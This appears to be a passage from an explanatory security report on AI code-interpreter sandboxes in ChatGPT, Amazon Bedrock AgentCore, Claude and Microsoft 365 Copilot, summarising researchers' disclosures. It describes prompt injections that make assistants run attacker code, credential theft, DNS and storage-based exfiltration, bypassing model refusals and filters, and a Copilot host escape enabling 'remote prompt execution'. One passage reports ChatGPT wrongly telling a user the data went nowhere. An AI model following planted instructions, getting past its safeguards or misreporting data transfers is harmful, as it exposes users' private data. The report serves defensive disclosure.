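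On the other side, the commenter ajross argued that "vulnerabilities are stacks". One wrong setting or driver bug could supply the missing escape, and root would then be half of a serious attack. Several people worried that if Microsoft pays nothing for a root flaw, whoever finds one has a reason to keep it secret until an escape turns up. One of them, DSMan195276, said Microsoft should either pay something for root in the container or stop calling it a vulnerability.

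Nobody in the thread could identify any harm from root access in this case. The concern is that having root already would let an attacker use a later escape sooner. For example, if someone publishes an escape that requires root and Microsoft takes ten days to update its hosts, an attacker who already has a secret way to become root can use the escape for all ten days. Everyone else would first have to find a way to become root.

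That concern applies only to escapes that need root. Another commenter, tptacek, thought unfixed escapes almost certainly existed, because a suitable flaw in the Linux kernel would be enough. But an attacker can exploit many kernel flaws from an ordinary account, without Eye Security's finding.

Root, or the mistake that led to it, has mattered in other cases. The researcher behind mbgsec had used a similar mistake a few years earlier to escape the code sandbox of Zapier, a company that automates office tasks. In 2026 Lahav became root in Copilot's sandbox through a different flaw and wrote that root there "isn't impactful on its own", although it was a step in the research that eventually reached the host. Microsoft's moderate rating fits this record reasonably well, since the flaw was worth fixing but exposed nothing by itself.

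### Files shared between a user's GPTs

Until May 2024, ChatGPT shared files between one user's GPTs, and reaching them did not require root access. Embrace The Red showed that an ordinary chat and a stranger's GPT reported the same machine name, and that a file created in the chat was visible from the GPT. Customers remained isolated from one another, but a user's private files were exposed to GPTs written by strangers.

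Users could do little about it. The sandbox reset after some idle time, but OpenAI did not say how long, and a method that once seemed to force a reset had stopped working. The advice was to delete files after each task or avoid uploading anything sensitive.

In its report to OpenAI, the blog recommended a separate container for every GPT session. OpenAI confirmed the security problem but didn't answer later questions about its progress, so the blog published the details after more than 90 days. By then, the only change the blog had noticed was that new GPTs had the code interpreter switched off by default. That helped builders who didn't need the interpreter, but it didn't separate the GPTs that used it.

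The June 2024 test with two simultaneous chats suggests that the fix worked. ChatGPT Work now allows sharing between tasks by design, so users who rely on it should know which tasks have handled files from strangers.

### Knowledge files that users could download

Suppose a buyer builds a GPT so that suppliers can ask about their own orders, and uploads a spreadsheet of every supplier's prices to its "knowledge", OpenAI's term for a GPT's reference files. If the code interpreter is on, that spreadsheet ends up in each supplier's sandbox, and any supplier can ask for it and read its rivals' prices.

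The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* reported on November 10, 2023 that users could get files that builders had uploaded just by asking. Within four days, OpenAI had added a warning to the upload screen that conversations may include file contents and that users can download the files when the code interpreter is on. In an undated test in the OpenAI forum thread *Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT*, a user opened one GPT, called a second GPT into the same chat, and downloaded a file from the second.

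Whether this is a flaw depends on what builders can reasonably expect. Marco Figueroa, who manages AI bug bounty programmes at Mozilla, told Dark Reading that people had put their organisations' confidential information into GPTs, thinking nobody else could get it. Figueroa called the visibility of ChatGPT's sandbox a design flaw and warned that it might help somebody find a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI replied that it did not consider any of this a vulnerability, and pointed to its warnings and its advice not to include anything users shouldn't know.

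OpenAI is right that if a user's code can read a file, the user can copy it. No setting inside the sandbox changes that. Switching off the code interpreter removes the direct download, but the model may still quote the file in its answers. A builder with confidential data has to keep it out of the GPT altogether, or have another system check who is asking and return only that person's data.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Its *Troubleshooting GPTs* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date, with a later date for some workspaces. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that the change affects every ChatGPT plan, and that existing GPTs stay usable until their retirement date. Personal accounts can no longer create new ones. OpenAI's 2026 guide for builders, *Creating and editing GPTs*, says that a GPT can have up to 20 knowledge files and still lists the code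 interpreter as an option. It neither repeats the download warning nor says that OpenAI has blocked downloads.

Builders may be able to move their instructions and knowledge into plugins, the replacement for GPTs. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains who can install, edit and share a plugin, but not whether someone who installs one can download the reference files. Until OpenAI documents this, a builder who migrates a confidential file should assume that every recipient can read it.

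### How an interpreter gets cloud credentials

A credential can be more valuable than a spreadsheet or price list because it can open systems outside the sandbox. The clearest documented example is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running AI agents. It includes a code interpreter that developers can rent, and each session gets its own microVM.

Credentials reach the code in five steps:

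1. When creating the interpreter, the developer can attach an execution role. The role might, for example, permit reading and writing files in one bucket, a named storage area in Amazon's S3 service.
2. When a session starts, AgentCore takes on that role and obtains temporary credentials for it.
3. AgentCore makes the credentials available through the microVM's metadata service, which gives programs in the microVM information about their environment.
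4. A program asks the metadata service for the credentials and uses them to sign a request, such as a request to read a file from the bucket.
5. AWS checks the signature and the role's permissions, then carries out the request.

These steps work the same way for an attacker's program as for the model's. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials". An attacker can do this without root, a kernel flaw or a sandbox escape in every network mode, including the one meant to isolate the interpreter.

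The role therefore determines how much damage an attacker can do. Suppose the buyer's company builds its own spreadsheet assistant on AgentCore and keeps files from 60 suppliers in one bucket. One supplier plants an instruction in a spreadsheet, and the model runs the supplier's code.

| Execution role | What the supplier's code can reach |
|---|---|
| None | Files the application has copied into the session |
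| Read and write access to the suppliers' bucket | All 60 suppliers' files, which it can also overwrite |
| Read and write access to all the company's buckets | Payroll, contracts and anything else stored there |

The sandbox is equally strong in all three rows. AWS advises developers to give the role only the permissions a job needs, and no more privileges than the people who can use the interpreter have. Without that second rule, an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll files could ask the interpreter to open them.

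### Credentials that work outside the sandbox

AgentCore's sandbox network mode was meant to cut the interpreter off from the internet. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in this mode could reach S3 but not some other AWS services. A developer might conclude that a broad role is harmless in this mode, because the code can't contact most of the services the role covers.

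Sonrai Security showed why that is a mistake by obtaining the role's credentials in the isolated mode and using them from its own computer, where the blocked services were available. The interpreter returned the credentials to its caller as ordinary program output, so the researchers didn't need a hidden route out. An attacker who plants instructions in a document doesn't see that output and needs another way to send the credentials out, such as DNS, the internet's name-lookup system.

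AgentCore rejected code containing certain text associated with the metadata service, but the researchers got past this filter. They reported this to AWS, which replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for giving their roles suitable permissions. AWS then published the guidance page quoted above.

The reply is consistent with how the service works, since a program that is supposed to read a bucket needs credentials for it. But a developer who saw the filter reject an attempt to read those credentials could easily have believed that AWS was withholding them from the code.

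Theft of this kind is also hard to trace. AWS's logs attribute the thief's actions to the interpreter's own identity, and the interpreter may routinely read files from a bucket anyway. By default, the logs don't record who has been running code in the interpreter.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the metadata service and reported its findings to AWS in November 2025. The service gave out credentials in response to a single simple request, without requiring a session token. Requiring a token would add little protection in a code interpreter, because hostile code can obtain one as easily as any other program.

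A token requirement matters more in AgentCore Runtime, the part of the service that runs the developer's agent and isn't supposed to run strangers' code. An attacker there might trick the agent's software into making a web request for them, which is called server-side request forgery. Requiring a token blocks many of these attacks because the attacker often controls only the request's address and so can't supply the token.

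Since February 14, 2026, AWS has limited newly deployed agents to the version of the metadata service that requires a token. Developers can switch off the old version on older agents. Code interpreters in accounts that already used the service still accept both versions. The change protects agents from a common web flaw, but code running in an interpreter can still get the interpreter's credentials as easily as before.

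Unit 42 also found that the metadata contained a pre-authorised Amazon address for uploading log files to AWS's storage. The address allowed uploads to only one location. AWS said its service used the address for logging and that the related keys and account numbers did not belong to customers. The exposure is therefore small, but it shows that an inventory based on the developer's settings can be incomplete.

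### Broad default roles

Many developers never write a role themselves. AWS offers a starter toolkit that creates one automatically. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026, reports that the role the toolkit created for an agent covered far more than that agent. The code interpreter has a separate role.

With that role, Unit 42 found, an attacker who had taken over one agent could do four things elsewhere in the same AWS account:

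- download the container images of other agents and of unrelated software, including any source code in them;
- read or alter other agents' stored memories of their conversations;
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters;
- start any other agent.

Access to another agent's memory also required that memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. The researchers found one in a configuration file inside a downloaded image, so the permission to download images also exposed the identifier needed to access the memory. The permission to use other interpreters is dangerous too, because code runs there with the interpreter's role. An agent with few rights could therefore gain the rights of the most privileged interpreter in the account.

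All of this stays within one customer's account. The attacker has to compromise one agent first, but the default role could then let them compromise all the others in that account. AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation that they are for development and testing.

A warning helps only the developers who read it, and Torkura (2026) wrote in *AgentCore or AgentSore* in June, two months after Unit 42's article, that the toolkit still shipped an overly permissive role. Torkura's company, Sonrai Security, Palo Alto Networks and BeyondTrust all sell cloud security, so they gain from alarming customers. But AWS's own guidance confirms their central claim, that any code in the microVM can get the role's credentials. Their articles demonstrate what an attacker could do and report no real theft by this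 route.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* (2026) extends the point to people who already have some access to a company's AWS account. One permission lets its holder run commands as root inside an agent's microVM without going through the model, so the model cannot refuse them. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes that permission. Someone who can create a new interpreter and assign it a role can also choose the most powerful role that AgentCore is allowed to use.

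BeyondTrust also warns about the default roles that the AWS console creates for agents. Customers often add permissions to these roles as their projects grow, and anyone who can run commands in the microVM can use those permissions too. The article includes no reply from AWS, but AWS already recommends granting the command permission only to those who need it.

An agent on AgentCore must have a role, but a code interpreter doesn't need one. BeyondTrust found that an interpreter created without a role has no role credentials to expose. The buyer's company could therefore let its application fetch each spreadsheet from the bucket and pass a copy to the interpreter. The supplier's code could still tamper with that copy, but it would have no credentials for reaching the other 59 suppliers' files.

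## How can data leave a sandbox that has no internet access?

A supplier who hides an instruction in a buyer's spreadsheet can't see what the chatbot's code prints when it follows that instruction, so the code needs outbound access to send the supplier any data it reads. Blocking ordinary internet connections is meant to prevent this.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers got data out of ChatGPT's sandbox, Amazon's AgentCore and Claude's interpreter despite restrictions on internet access. They used either DNS or a service the provider had deliberately left reachable. The code stayed inside the sandbox, so neither method depended on any outbound access the host might have.

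### How a name lookup carries data out

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses, while people and programs mostly use names such as example.com. DNS, the Domain Name System, translates the names. Mockapetris (1987), in *RFC 1035*, one of the standards that define the system, describes a lookup that works roughly like this:

1. A program asks a service called a resolver for the address that belongs to a name.
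2. If the resolver has looked up that name recently, it answers from a stored copy.
3. Otherwise it asks a name server elsewhere. That server either answers or refers the resolver to another server, and the resolver continues until it finds one that holds the answer.
4. The resolver passes the answer back to the program, which can now try to connect to the address.

A firewall that blocks connections stops the program after the fourth step. By then the resolver has already sent the name to an outside server, so the sandboxed code never has to contact that server itself.

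Anyone can register a domain and run the name server that answers lookups for it. If the supplier's code looks up a name in the supplier's own domain, and part of that name is a figure from the buyer's spreadsheet, the supplier's name server receives the figure, even if the name doesn't lead to a real computer.

Information can also travel into the sandbox, because the supplier controls the server's answers. Code in the sandbox can read instructions from a series of answers and send back the results in further lookups. Security researchers call this DNS tunnelling.

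### How many lookups would a file need?

DNS was not designed to carry files, and its limits on domain names make it slow at doing so. Mockapetris's specification allows letters, digits and hyphens in a name, and ignores case. Each character therefore has 37 possible values, compared with 256 for a byte, so encoding a byte takes about 1.54 characters. A 100-kilobyte file needs about 154,000 characters.

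A DNS name consists of labels separated by dots, each with at most 63 characters. The whole name can take up 255 bytes, but Microsoft's *What is the real maximum length of a DNS name?* explains that this limit applies to the form in which computers store the name, which is slightly longer than the written form. A written name can therefore have at most 253 characters. The dots and the attacker's own domain, perhaps 20 characters long, leave about 230 for data.

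Dividing 154,000 by 230 gives about 670 lookups for the file. If the attacker puts data in only one label per name, the file needs about 2,400 lookups. These are rough estimates, and a real attacker would need somewhat more lookups because the pieces have to be put back in order and some lookups get lost.

A burst of 670 lookups is easy to notice. *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor* (Fisher, 2026) advises AgentCore's customers to watch the number of lookups, how random the names look, and whether many lookups go to a single domain. Copying a file this way would probably show up on all three measures. An attacker can use shorter names to make each lookup look more normal, but then needs more lookups to copy the same file.

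Spreading the lookups over time helps the attacker more, since 670 lookups in a four-hour session come to fewer than three a minute. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) argues that methods designed to detect fast tunnelling can miss malware that leaks data slowly. Its own method analyses logs collected over a long period. In tests with tunnelling tools and simulations of known malware, it produced false alarms less than 0.002 percent of the time. But a code interpreter session may end before the log is long enough to analyse, in which case the provider learns of the leak only afterwards.

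*Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) moves the check for leaks into the DNS resolver, so a network operator can respond while data is still leaking. The resolver has to handle many lookups per second, so the method keeps its running record in a fixed amount of memory.

Both approaches have trouble with small secrets, which take too few lookups to trigger an alarm based on volume. A 1,000-character summary of a contract fits in about seven lookups, and the buyer's average order value fits in one.

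Providers of hosted interpreters can block this kind of leak more easily than they can detect it. Adding up a column of figures doesn't require looking up any outside names, so the resolver can refuse every name except those of the services the sandbox is meant to use. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says DNS can be used to enforce security policy as well as to spot warning signs. In early 2026, neither ChatGPT's sandbox nor AgentCore's had a restriction that prevented data from leaving through DNS.

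### Check Point's leak from ChatGPT

On March 30, 2026, Check Point Research published a demonstration of DNS tunnelling from ChatGPT's sandbox. Direct connections to outside computers failed, as OpenAI had documented. DNS lookups still worked because the sandbox used them in normal operation.

The attack required the victim to paste a malicious prompt into a conversation. This could plausibly happen, since many websites offer prompts for people to copy. Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise the malicious prompt as a way to unlock paid features for free. The user would then expect it to contain odd instructions and unreadable text.

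After that single prompt, every new message in the conversation could leak. The attacker decided in advance what to collect, such as the user's words, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions. Conclusions are often the best choice because they are short and contain the most valuable information. In the buyer's case, one sentence naming the cheapest supplier and its price might be worth more than all 412 rows.

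An attacker who builds a customised GPT doesn't need to persuade anyone to paste a prompt. In the test of Check Point's doctor GPT, a user uploaded a PDF of lab results, described symptoms and asked for help. The GPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment.

GPTs can also send data to outside services legitimately through Actions. Before an Action sends anything, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. The user of the doctor GPT saw no such request. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not and that the file was stored only in a secure internal location.

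According to Check Point, the model did not identify the lookups as a data transfer because it treated the sandbox as unable to send data out. A safeguard that relies on the model to detect transfers fails in this situation.

The researchers also used the channel to control the victim's sandbox remotely. They sent commands to a program running there and received the results on their own server. They had to deceive the model only once, at the start. After that, the commands and results did not pass through the model, so its refusals and the checks on its replies did not apply. The researchers could access any files in the sandbox, but Check Point did not report reaching the host or another user's sandbox.

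OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. It completed its fix on February 20, 2026, more than five weeks before the publication. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously. Outsiders can't check this because the relevant records would be in OpenAI's logs, and even there, a leak consisting of a few short lookups is hard to find.

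The finding also weakens the evidence from earlier failed attempts to connect from ChatGPT's sandbox, because those attempts would have failed even with the DNS route open. In a later user report, from July 2026, the sandbox could not look up any outside address. This is better evidence, and it fits with OpenAI's fix.

### What did AWS mean by "complete isolation"?

Developers who rent AgentCore's code interpreter choose one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer configures. Sandbox mode is the simpler way to restrict network access, and AWS originally described it as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

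BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) shows that code in this mode can still send data out through DNS. The researchers had code in the sandbox try to contact their own server. The connection failed, but the server's log recorded the name lookup. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, so they built a two-way channel over DNS and used it to control the interpreter and copy invented customer records from a storage bucket that its execution role could read.

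Unit 42 found the same problem independently. Its researchers saw an upload address for AWS's log files in the interpreter's metadata. The address made sense only if the sandbox could reach Amazon's S3 storage service, and to do that, code in the sandbox had to be able to look up S3's domain name. The researchers confirmed that it could, then tried a domain name unrelated to AWS, which also worked. They then sent a test lookup containing a made-up secret, and it reached their own name server.

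AWS took more than seven months to settle on a response.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that lookups leave the sandbox |
| September 4 | AWS reproduces the problem |
| October 20 | BeyondTrust submits its demonstration of remote control |
| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors"; Unit 42 submits its own report |
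| December 23 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| April 15 | AWS blocks DNS tunnelling from Sandbox mode |

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode existed for work that relied on data in S3, and that the code needed DNS to use S3. Customers who wanted complete isolation could choose VPC mode, where they could also control and monitor DNS. AWS thanked BeyondTrust's researcher for prompting it to clarify the documentation.

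BeyondTrust replied that the lookups violated the isolation customers had clearly been led to expect. It saw Sandbox mode as the last defence against an attacker who could already run code in the interpreter. Unit 42 added that customers who trusted the word "sandbox" often gave these interpreters powerful roles they would never have given one with internet access.

AWS's argument explains why the code needed to look up S3's domain name, but not why it could look up other domain names. The argument also doesn't fit well with the score AWS had given the problem, 7.5 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, which is high for expected behavior. The researcher received a $100 gift card.

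S3 kept working after the April repair stopped lookups of outside names, which largely settled the technical question of whether it needed them. AWS has not explained the "other factors" that made it withdraw the first fix, so there may have been a good reason for the delay, such as the fix breaking customers' programs. But while the route stayed open, customers who had read only the original documentation were relying on a promise that AWS knew was wrong.

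Gebala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* reports an independent test on April 26. In Sandbox mode, DNS lookups of outside domains failed. The names of several AWS services still resolved, but the code could connect only to S3.

VPC mode, which AWS had recommended for complete isolation, did worse in the same test. Gebala's private network had no connection to the internet, and direct connections from the interpreter failed. But the interpreter could still look up outside domain names, because private networks on AWS use Amazon's DNS resolver by default, and it answers queries for any name. After Gebala added a DNS firewall that allowed only AWS names, the outside lookups failed too. Gebala did not set up a server to receive data, so the test found an open route but did not demonstrate a leak.

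AWS had told customers that they could use such a firewall in VPC mode. A customer who switched to VPC mode without setting one up would have moved from a mode that AWS repaired in April to one where the route was still open. Many customers probably skipped this step, since Gebala notes that most tutorials leave it out.

AWS now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access" to its services, including S3. AWS also has an automated check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that customers can run on their own settings. It marks an interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode rather than a private network mode.

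### Storage that belongs to someone else

Data could still leave AgentCore's Sandbox mode after the DNS route was closed. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* describes a second route, through the S3 access that AWS provides on purpose.

S3 holds storage buckets for many customers, all reached through the same service. A network rule that allows S3 therefore allows access to a bucket the supplier has rented as well as to the buyer's company's own. Sonrai Security found that code in Sandbox mode could read from and write to buckets in other organisations' accounts. The interpreter did not need an execution role, because a bucket's owner decides who may use it, and an attacker can give the victim's code access to the attacker's own bucket.

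This route is much faster than DNS. The 100-kilobyte file that needs about 670 DNS lookups can be sent in a single upload. The researchers also used this route to control the interpreter. They left commands in the outside bucket, and code in the sandbox collected them and wrote back the results.

Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, because the interpreter's access to S3 works as AWS designed and documented it. AWS can't know which buckets a customer's program needs, and imposing a limit now could break existing work. A customer who knows which buckets the program needs can use VPC mode and set a policy that permits only those. The buyer's company, for example, would permit only the bucket holding the suppliers' files.

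Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quotes Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, who argued from the DNS finding that "perimeter controls are architecturally insufficient" for AI agents that run code. AWS's repair is evidence against that, since an ordinary restriction on lookups closed the DNS route. The S3 route gives his claim more support, but there too the perimeter allowed more than the job required, and a stricter policy on it would stop the leak.

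### Claude and Anthropic's own file service

In October 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported a similar weakness in Anthropic's interpreter. Anthropic had recently given Claude's sandbox limited network access. By default, the sandbox could connect only to an approved list of domains, mostly sources of software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own programming interface, which developers use to access Claude and store files.

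Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a sandbox that checked where a request was going but not whose account it would use. Code in a victim's sandbox could therefore upload the victim's data to Anthropic's file service under the attacker's account, and the attacker could then download it. The service accepted up to 30 megabytes at once, an amount that would take about 200,000 lookups to send through DNS.

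The attack worked only if network access was on and Claude followed an instruction planted in something it read. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that network access was on by default on certain plans. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a malicious document. Claude then retrieved the user's last conversation through its memory feature, saved it in the sandbox and uploaded it, so the attack could take more than the files the user had supplied for the task. Claude often refused to follow the planted instruction, but Rehberger found a way past the refusals.

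Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, treating the flaw as a model safety issue. Rehberger objected that protecting users from adversaries, rather than accidents, is a matter of security. On October 30 Anthropic agreed that such leaks were in scope and said it had closed the report because of a process error.

The objection was a good one, because the flaw could be fixed without depending on the model. Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's documentation had instead warned users that Claude could be tricked into sending information to malicious third parties, and recommended that they watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

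Three months later, the same route was still open in a new product, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, so it is not a hosted interpreter, but it used a similar list of permitted domains. The security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview. A document with hidden instructions made Cowork upload a confidential loan estimate to an attacker's account without asking the user to approve anything. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it.

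PromptArmor also criticised Anthropic's advice, repeated for Cowork, to watch for suspicious behaviour. It agreed with Willison that this was unfair to ask of people who aren't programmers. Someone who asks for help with a folder of property documents can't be expected to judge whether a request to Anthropic's own servers is legitimate.

In its own account of the Cowork flaw, published in May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had thought of the list of permitted domains as a filter on destinations, but now considers such a list a "capability grant". Permitting a domain permits everything that anyone can do there. In this case, that included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

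Anthropic fixed the flaw in Cowork by putting a proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect requests to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session and rejects any that use another account's key. The check happens inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other developer's program. The description of this fix doesn't mention the same change for Claude's hosted interpreter, where Rehberger found the flaw.

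Anthropic adds that the established isolation software in its products, including gVisor, had been dependable, and that the failure was in a proxy it had written itself. Rehberger warned that other domains on Anthropic's default list might allow similar attacks. Developers who write their own lists face the same risk, because data could leave through any permitted host that accepts uploads from strangers.

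Data can also leave through a permitted destination that is not on the internet. Check Point later transferred a victim's email through OpenAI's internal package service, and blocking every outside connection and lookup would not have stopped it.

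## What happened when researchers got from Copilot's sandbox to the host?

Outside connections and name lookups failed in the sandbox behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Microsoft's assistant, so Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs had to escape to the host to get data out. The resulting attack, which Rubrik calls ChatMate, starts with a malicious document and eventually lets an attacker ask the victim's Copilot questions and read the answers.

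The attack crossed five boundaries, each of which failed for a different reason.

| Boundary | Why it failed | What the attacker gained | What still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | The model misjudged the code | Any code, under an ordinary account | The root account, the container and the network block |
| Ordinary account | A start-up script had the wrong permissions | Root in the sandbox | The container and the network block |
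| Container | An unauthenticated service on the host mishandled file names | Root on the host | The separation from other tenants |
| Network block | It covered the sandbox but not the host | A connection to the attacker's server | Mail, calendar and files outside the session |
| Separation between the sandbox and the user's Microsoft 365 data | Copilot followed instructions in a program's output | Answers drawn from what the user could read | The user's own permissions and Copilot's limit on turns |

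### Root in the sandbox

Copilot refused to run code that inspected the sandbox, but Lahav got past the refusals. The code ran under an ordinary account in a well-defended container. A local proxy rejected every web request. The cloud's metadata service, which hands out credentials in Amazon's AgentCore, did not respond. Taking over most of Microsoft's helper programs would have given no extra access, because they ran under the same account as the user's code.

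One program, the script that starts everything else in the container, did run as root. Microsoft had left this script editable by the ordinary account, so anyone who could run code in the sandbox could add commands that would run as root. The fix for this kind of flaw is to let only root edit files that run as root.

Using the flaw was harder than finding it. If the program that receives code stopped working, Microsoft's Azure cloud treated the session as dead and replaced the whole sandbox. Repeated attempts failed this way until Lahav rebuilt the environment on a separate machine and found the mistake there.

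Root access gave an attacker almost nothing directly, as Eye Security had found a year earlier, because the container was disposable and still behind the same network block. Its one use for a researcher was to watch the traffic between the sandbox and the systems that controlled it, which showed which product Copilot's sandbox was built on.

### A sandbox that anyone can rent

The product was Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, which developers can rent to run untrusted code. Microsoft had publicly announced in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more* (Chu, 2024) that Copilot used the product for data analysis, running more than 400,000 sessions a day. An attacker who had read that announcement could have skipped the step that Lahav needed root for.

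Lahav opened sessions in a personal Azure account and found the same files and services as in Copilot. The root flaw worked there unchanged. Lahav could then use an ordinary program to send code to the sandbox through Microsoft's documented interface, without going through the chatbot, so the safety layer no longer slowed the research. A real attack on a Copilot user would still have to get past that layer.

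The findings mattered beyond Copilot because a flaw in dynamic sessions affected every developer who used the product. Dynamic sessions run on Azure Container Apps, a service for hosting applications, which runs on Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), Microsoft's service for managing containers across many machines. A flaw in the infrastructure these services share could affect all of them.

Lahav already had a candidate from early in the research, a network service of unknown purpose that had answered from somewhere outside the container, but only with error messages. The same service was also reachable from an ordinary Container App and present on AKS hosts. In a rented application, Lahav could automate the tests and send far more requests than anyone could through a chat window.

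### From the sandbox to the host

The service belonged to a feature called image streaming, which lets a host start a container before it has finished downloading the container's image. Customers' code was never meant to use it. The service accepted connections only from programs on its own machine and did not check their identity.

In dynamic sessions, the sandbox had access to the host's network, so hostile code inside the container could contact the service as if it were one of the host's own programs. Developers often leave authentication out of such a service because they assume that any program able to reach it is trusted, which was false here.

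The service also had two flaws in how it handled requests. It used a name supplied by the caller to decide where to store settings files, without checking that the location was inside the intended folder, a flaw called path traversal. It also copied the name into the file unchecked, so a caller could add their own settings, which is a form of injection. Because the service ran as root, these flaws affected files that only root may change.

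At first none of this seemed useful, because Lahav could make the service create files but could not see them, and assumed they were in another isolated container. After a break of about a month, Lahav worked out from the service's replies that the service was writing to the host's disk. By combining the flaws, Lahav could change important files on the host and then run code there as root.

The escape relied on a poorly secured service that sandboxed code could reach over the network, a danger described in gVisor's security model. It did not use a flaw in the Linux kernel, so an up-to-date kernel would not have prevented it. Requiring authentication, checking the names, or keeping the sandbox off the host's network would have stopped this step of the attack.

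### What did root on the host expose?

Lahav first checked whether other tenants' containers were reachable, and they were not. *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, an attendee's notes on the talk at the Black Hat security conference, records that no other tenant shared the host, which was a virtual machine. So an attacker with full control of the host could still steal from only one customer's session.

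This matches Microsoft's promise in *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* that each session is "fully isolated by a Hyper-V boundary". Hyper-V is Microsoft's software for running virtual machines. Lahav probably reached the virtual machine inside that boundary, in which case the attack broke out of the container but not out of the stronger isolation around it. The study is good evidence that Microsoft kept tenants on separate machines, but Lahav describes no attempt to attack Hyper-V itself, so there is little evidence here of how hard it would be to cross between them.

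On the same page, Microsoft recommends these sessions for code that could harm "the host system or other users". Microsoft's design protected other users, but the host's own defences failed.

The host also had internet access, which it needed to download container images and communicate with Azure's control systems. Microsoft had applied its network block to the sandbox but not to the host, so code running as root on the host could connect to an attacker's server.

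Lahav could now get files out of the session, and set up a program that watched for uploaded documents and sent copies out through the host. If the buyer in the earlier example had uploaded a malicious form from one supplier and then a rival's price list in the same session, the first supplier would have received the price list.

Lahav found this result a little disappointing. Copilot could search the user's mail, calendar, chats and online files, but almost none of that data entered the sandbox. An attacker with root on the host got no password for the user's mailbox and no direct way to search it. For about a week, Lahav believed that an attacker could get at most the files that passed through the session.

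### Sandbox output as a route back to the assistant

The sandbox has no access to the user's mail, but the model does, and the model reads whatever a program in the sandbox prints.

An attacker who controls a program's output also needs a prompt injection that makes the model follow it, because the model should treat printed text such as "search the user's mail" as data. In ChatMate, hidden instructions in a single document made Copilot run the attacker's code and then treat the output as further instructions.

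Suppose the first supplier has sent the buyer such a document, disguised as a form to fill in. The buyer uploads it and asks Copilot for help. The supplier, connected through the host, types a question asking for the lowest price anyone else has offered. The question reaches the sandbox and appears in the program's output. Copilot reads it, searches the buyer's mail with the buyer's permissions, and finds the rival's offer of $235 for an average order. Copilot then passes the answer back into the sandbox, and it reaches the supplier through the host.

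The supplier can now ask when the buyer will decide, or who has to approve the order. With an instruction written in advance, the supplier would have had to guess which questions were worth asking. According to *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, the attacker in the Black Hat demonstration asked what was on the victim's calendar, learned of a meeting about buying a company, and then asked about that company.

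Rubrik calls this ability "remote prompt execution", after remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. Here the attacker runs prompts in someone else's assistant. Copilot still enforces the victim's permissions, but that doesn't help much, because the attacker's prompts run under the victim's identity. The attacker can reach any file that Copilot can open for the victim, which probably includes the payroll files if the victim is a finance director.

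The exchange ended when Copilot reached its maximum number of turns for a task. According to the notes, Copilot also could not edit the user's files, so the attacker could not encrypt them and demand a ransom.

### How much did the demonstration prove?

Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Lahav recorded the final demonstration, so the outside connection in the video is simulated. Lahav states that everything else in it is real. The video is good evidence that Copilot would follow a series of instructions arriving through program output, but weaker evidence that the whole attack would run from start to finish over a real connection.

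There is little doubt about the missing part. Lahav reports having already sent uploaded documents out over the host's internet connection, and the same connection can also bring short questions in. Microsoft also paid for the finding, which supports the account at least as far as the escape to the host.

In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's summary for a general audience, Fiehler (2026) goes further than the study by calling the attack "relatively easy to do" and nearly impossible to detect. Using the finished attack would have required little more than persuading a victim to upload a document, but building it took five separate flaws and repeated failed attempts. Lahav describes what the victim would see in the chat but does not report testing whether Microsoft's monitoring would have detected a compromised host.

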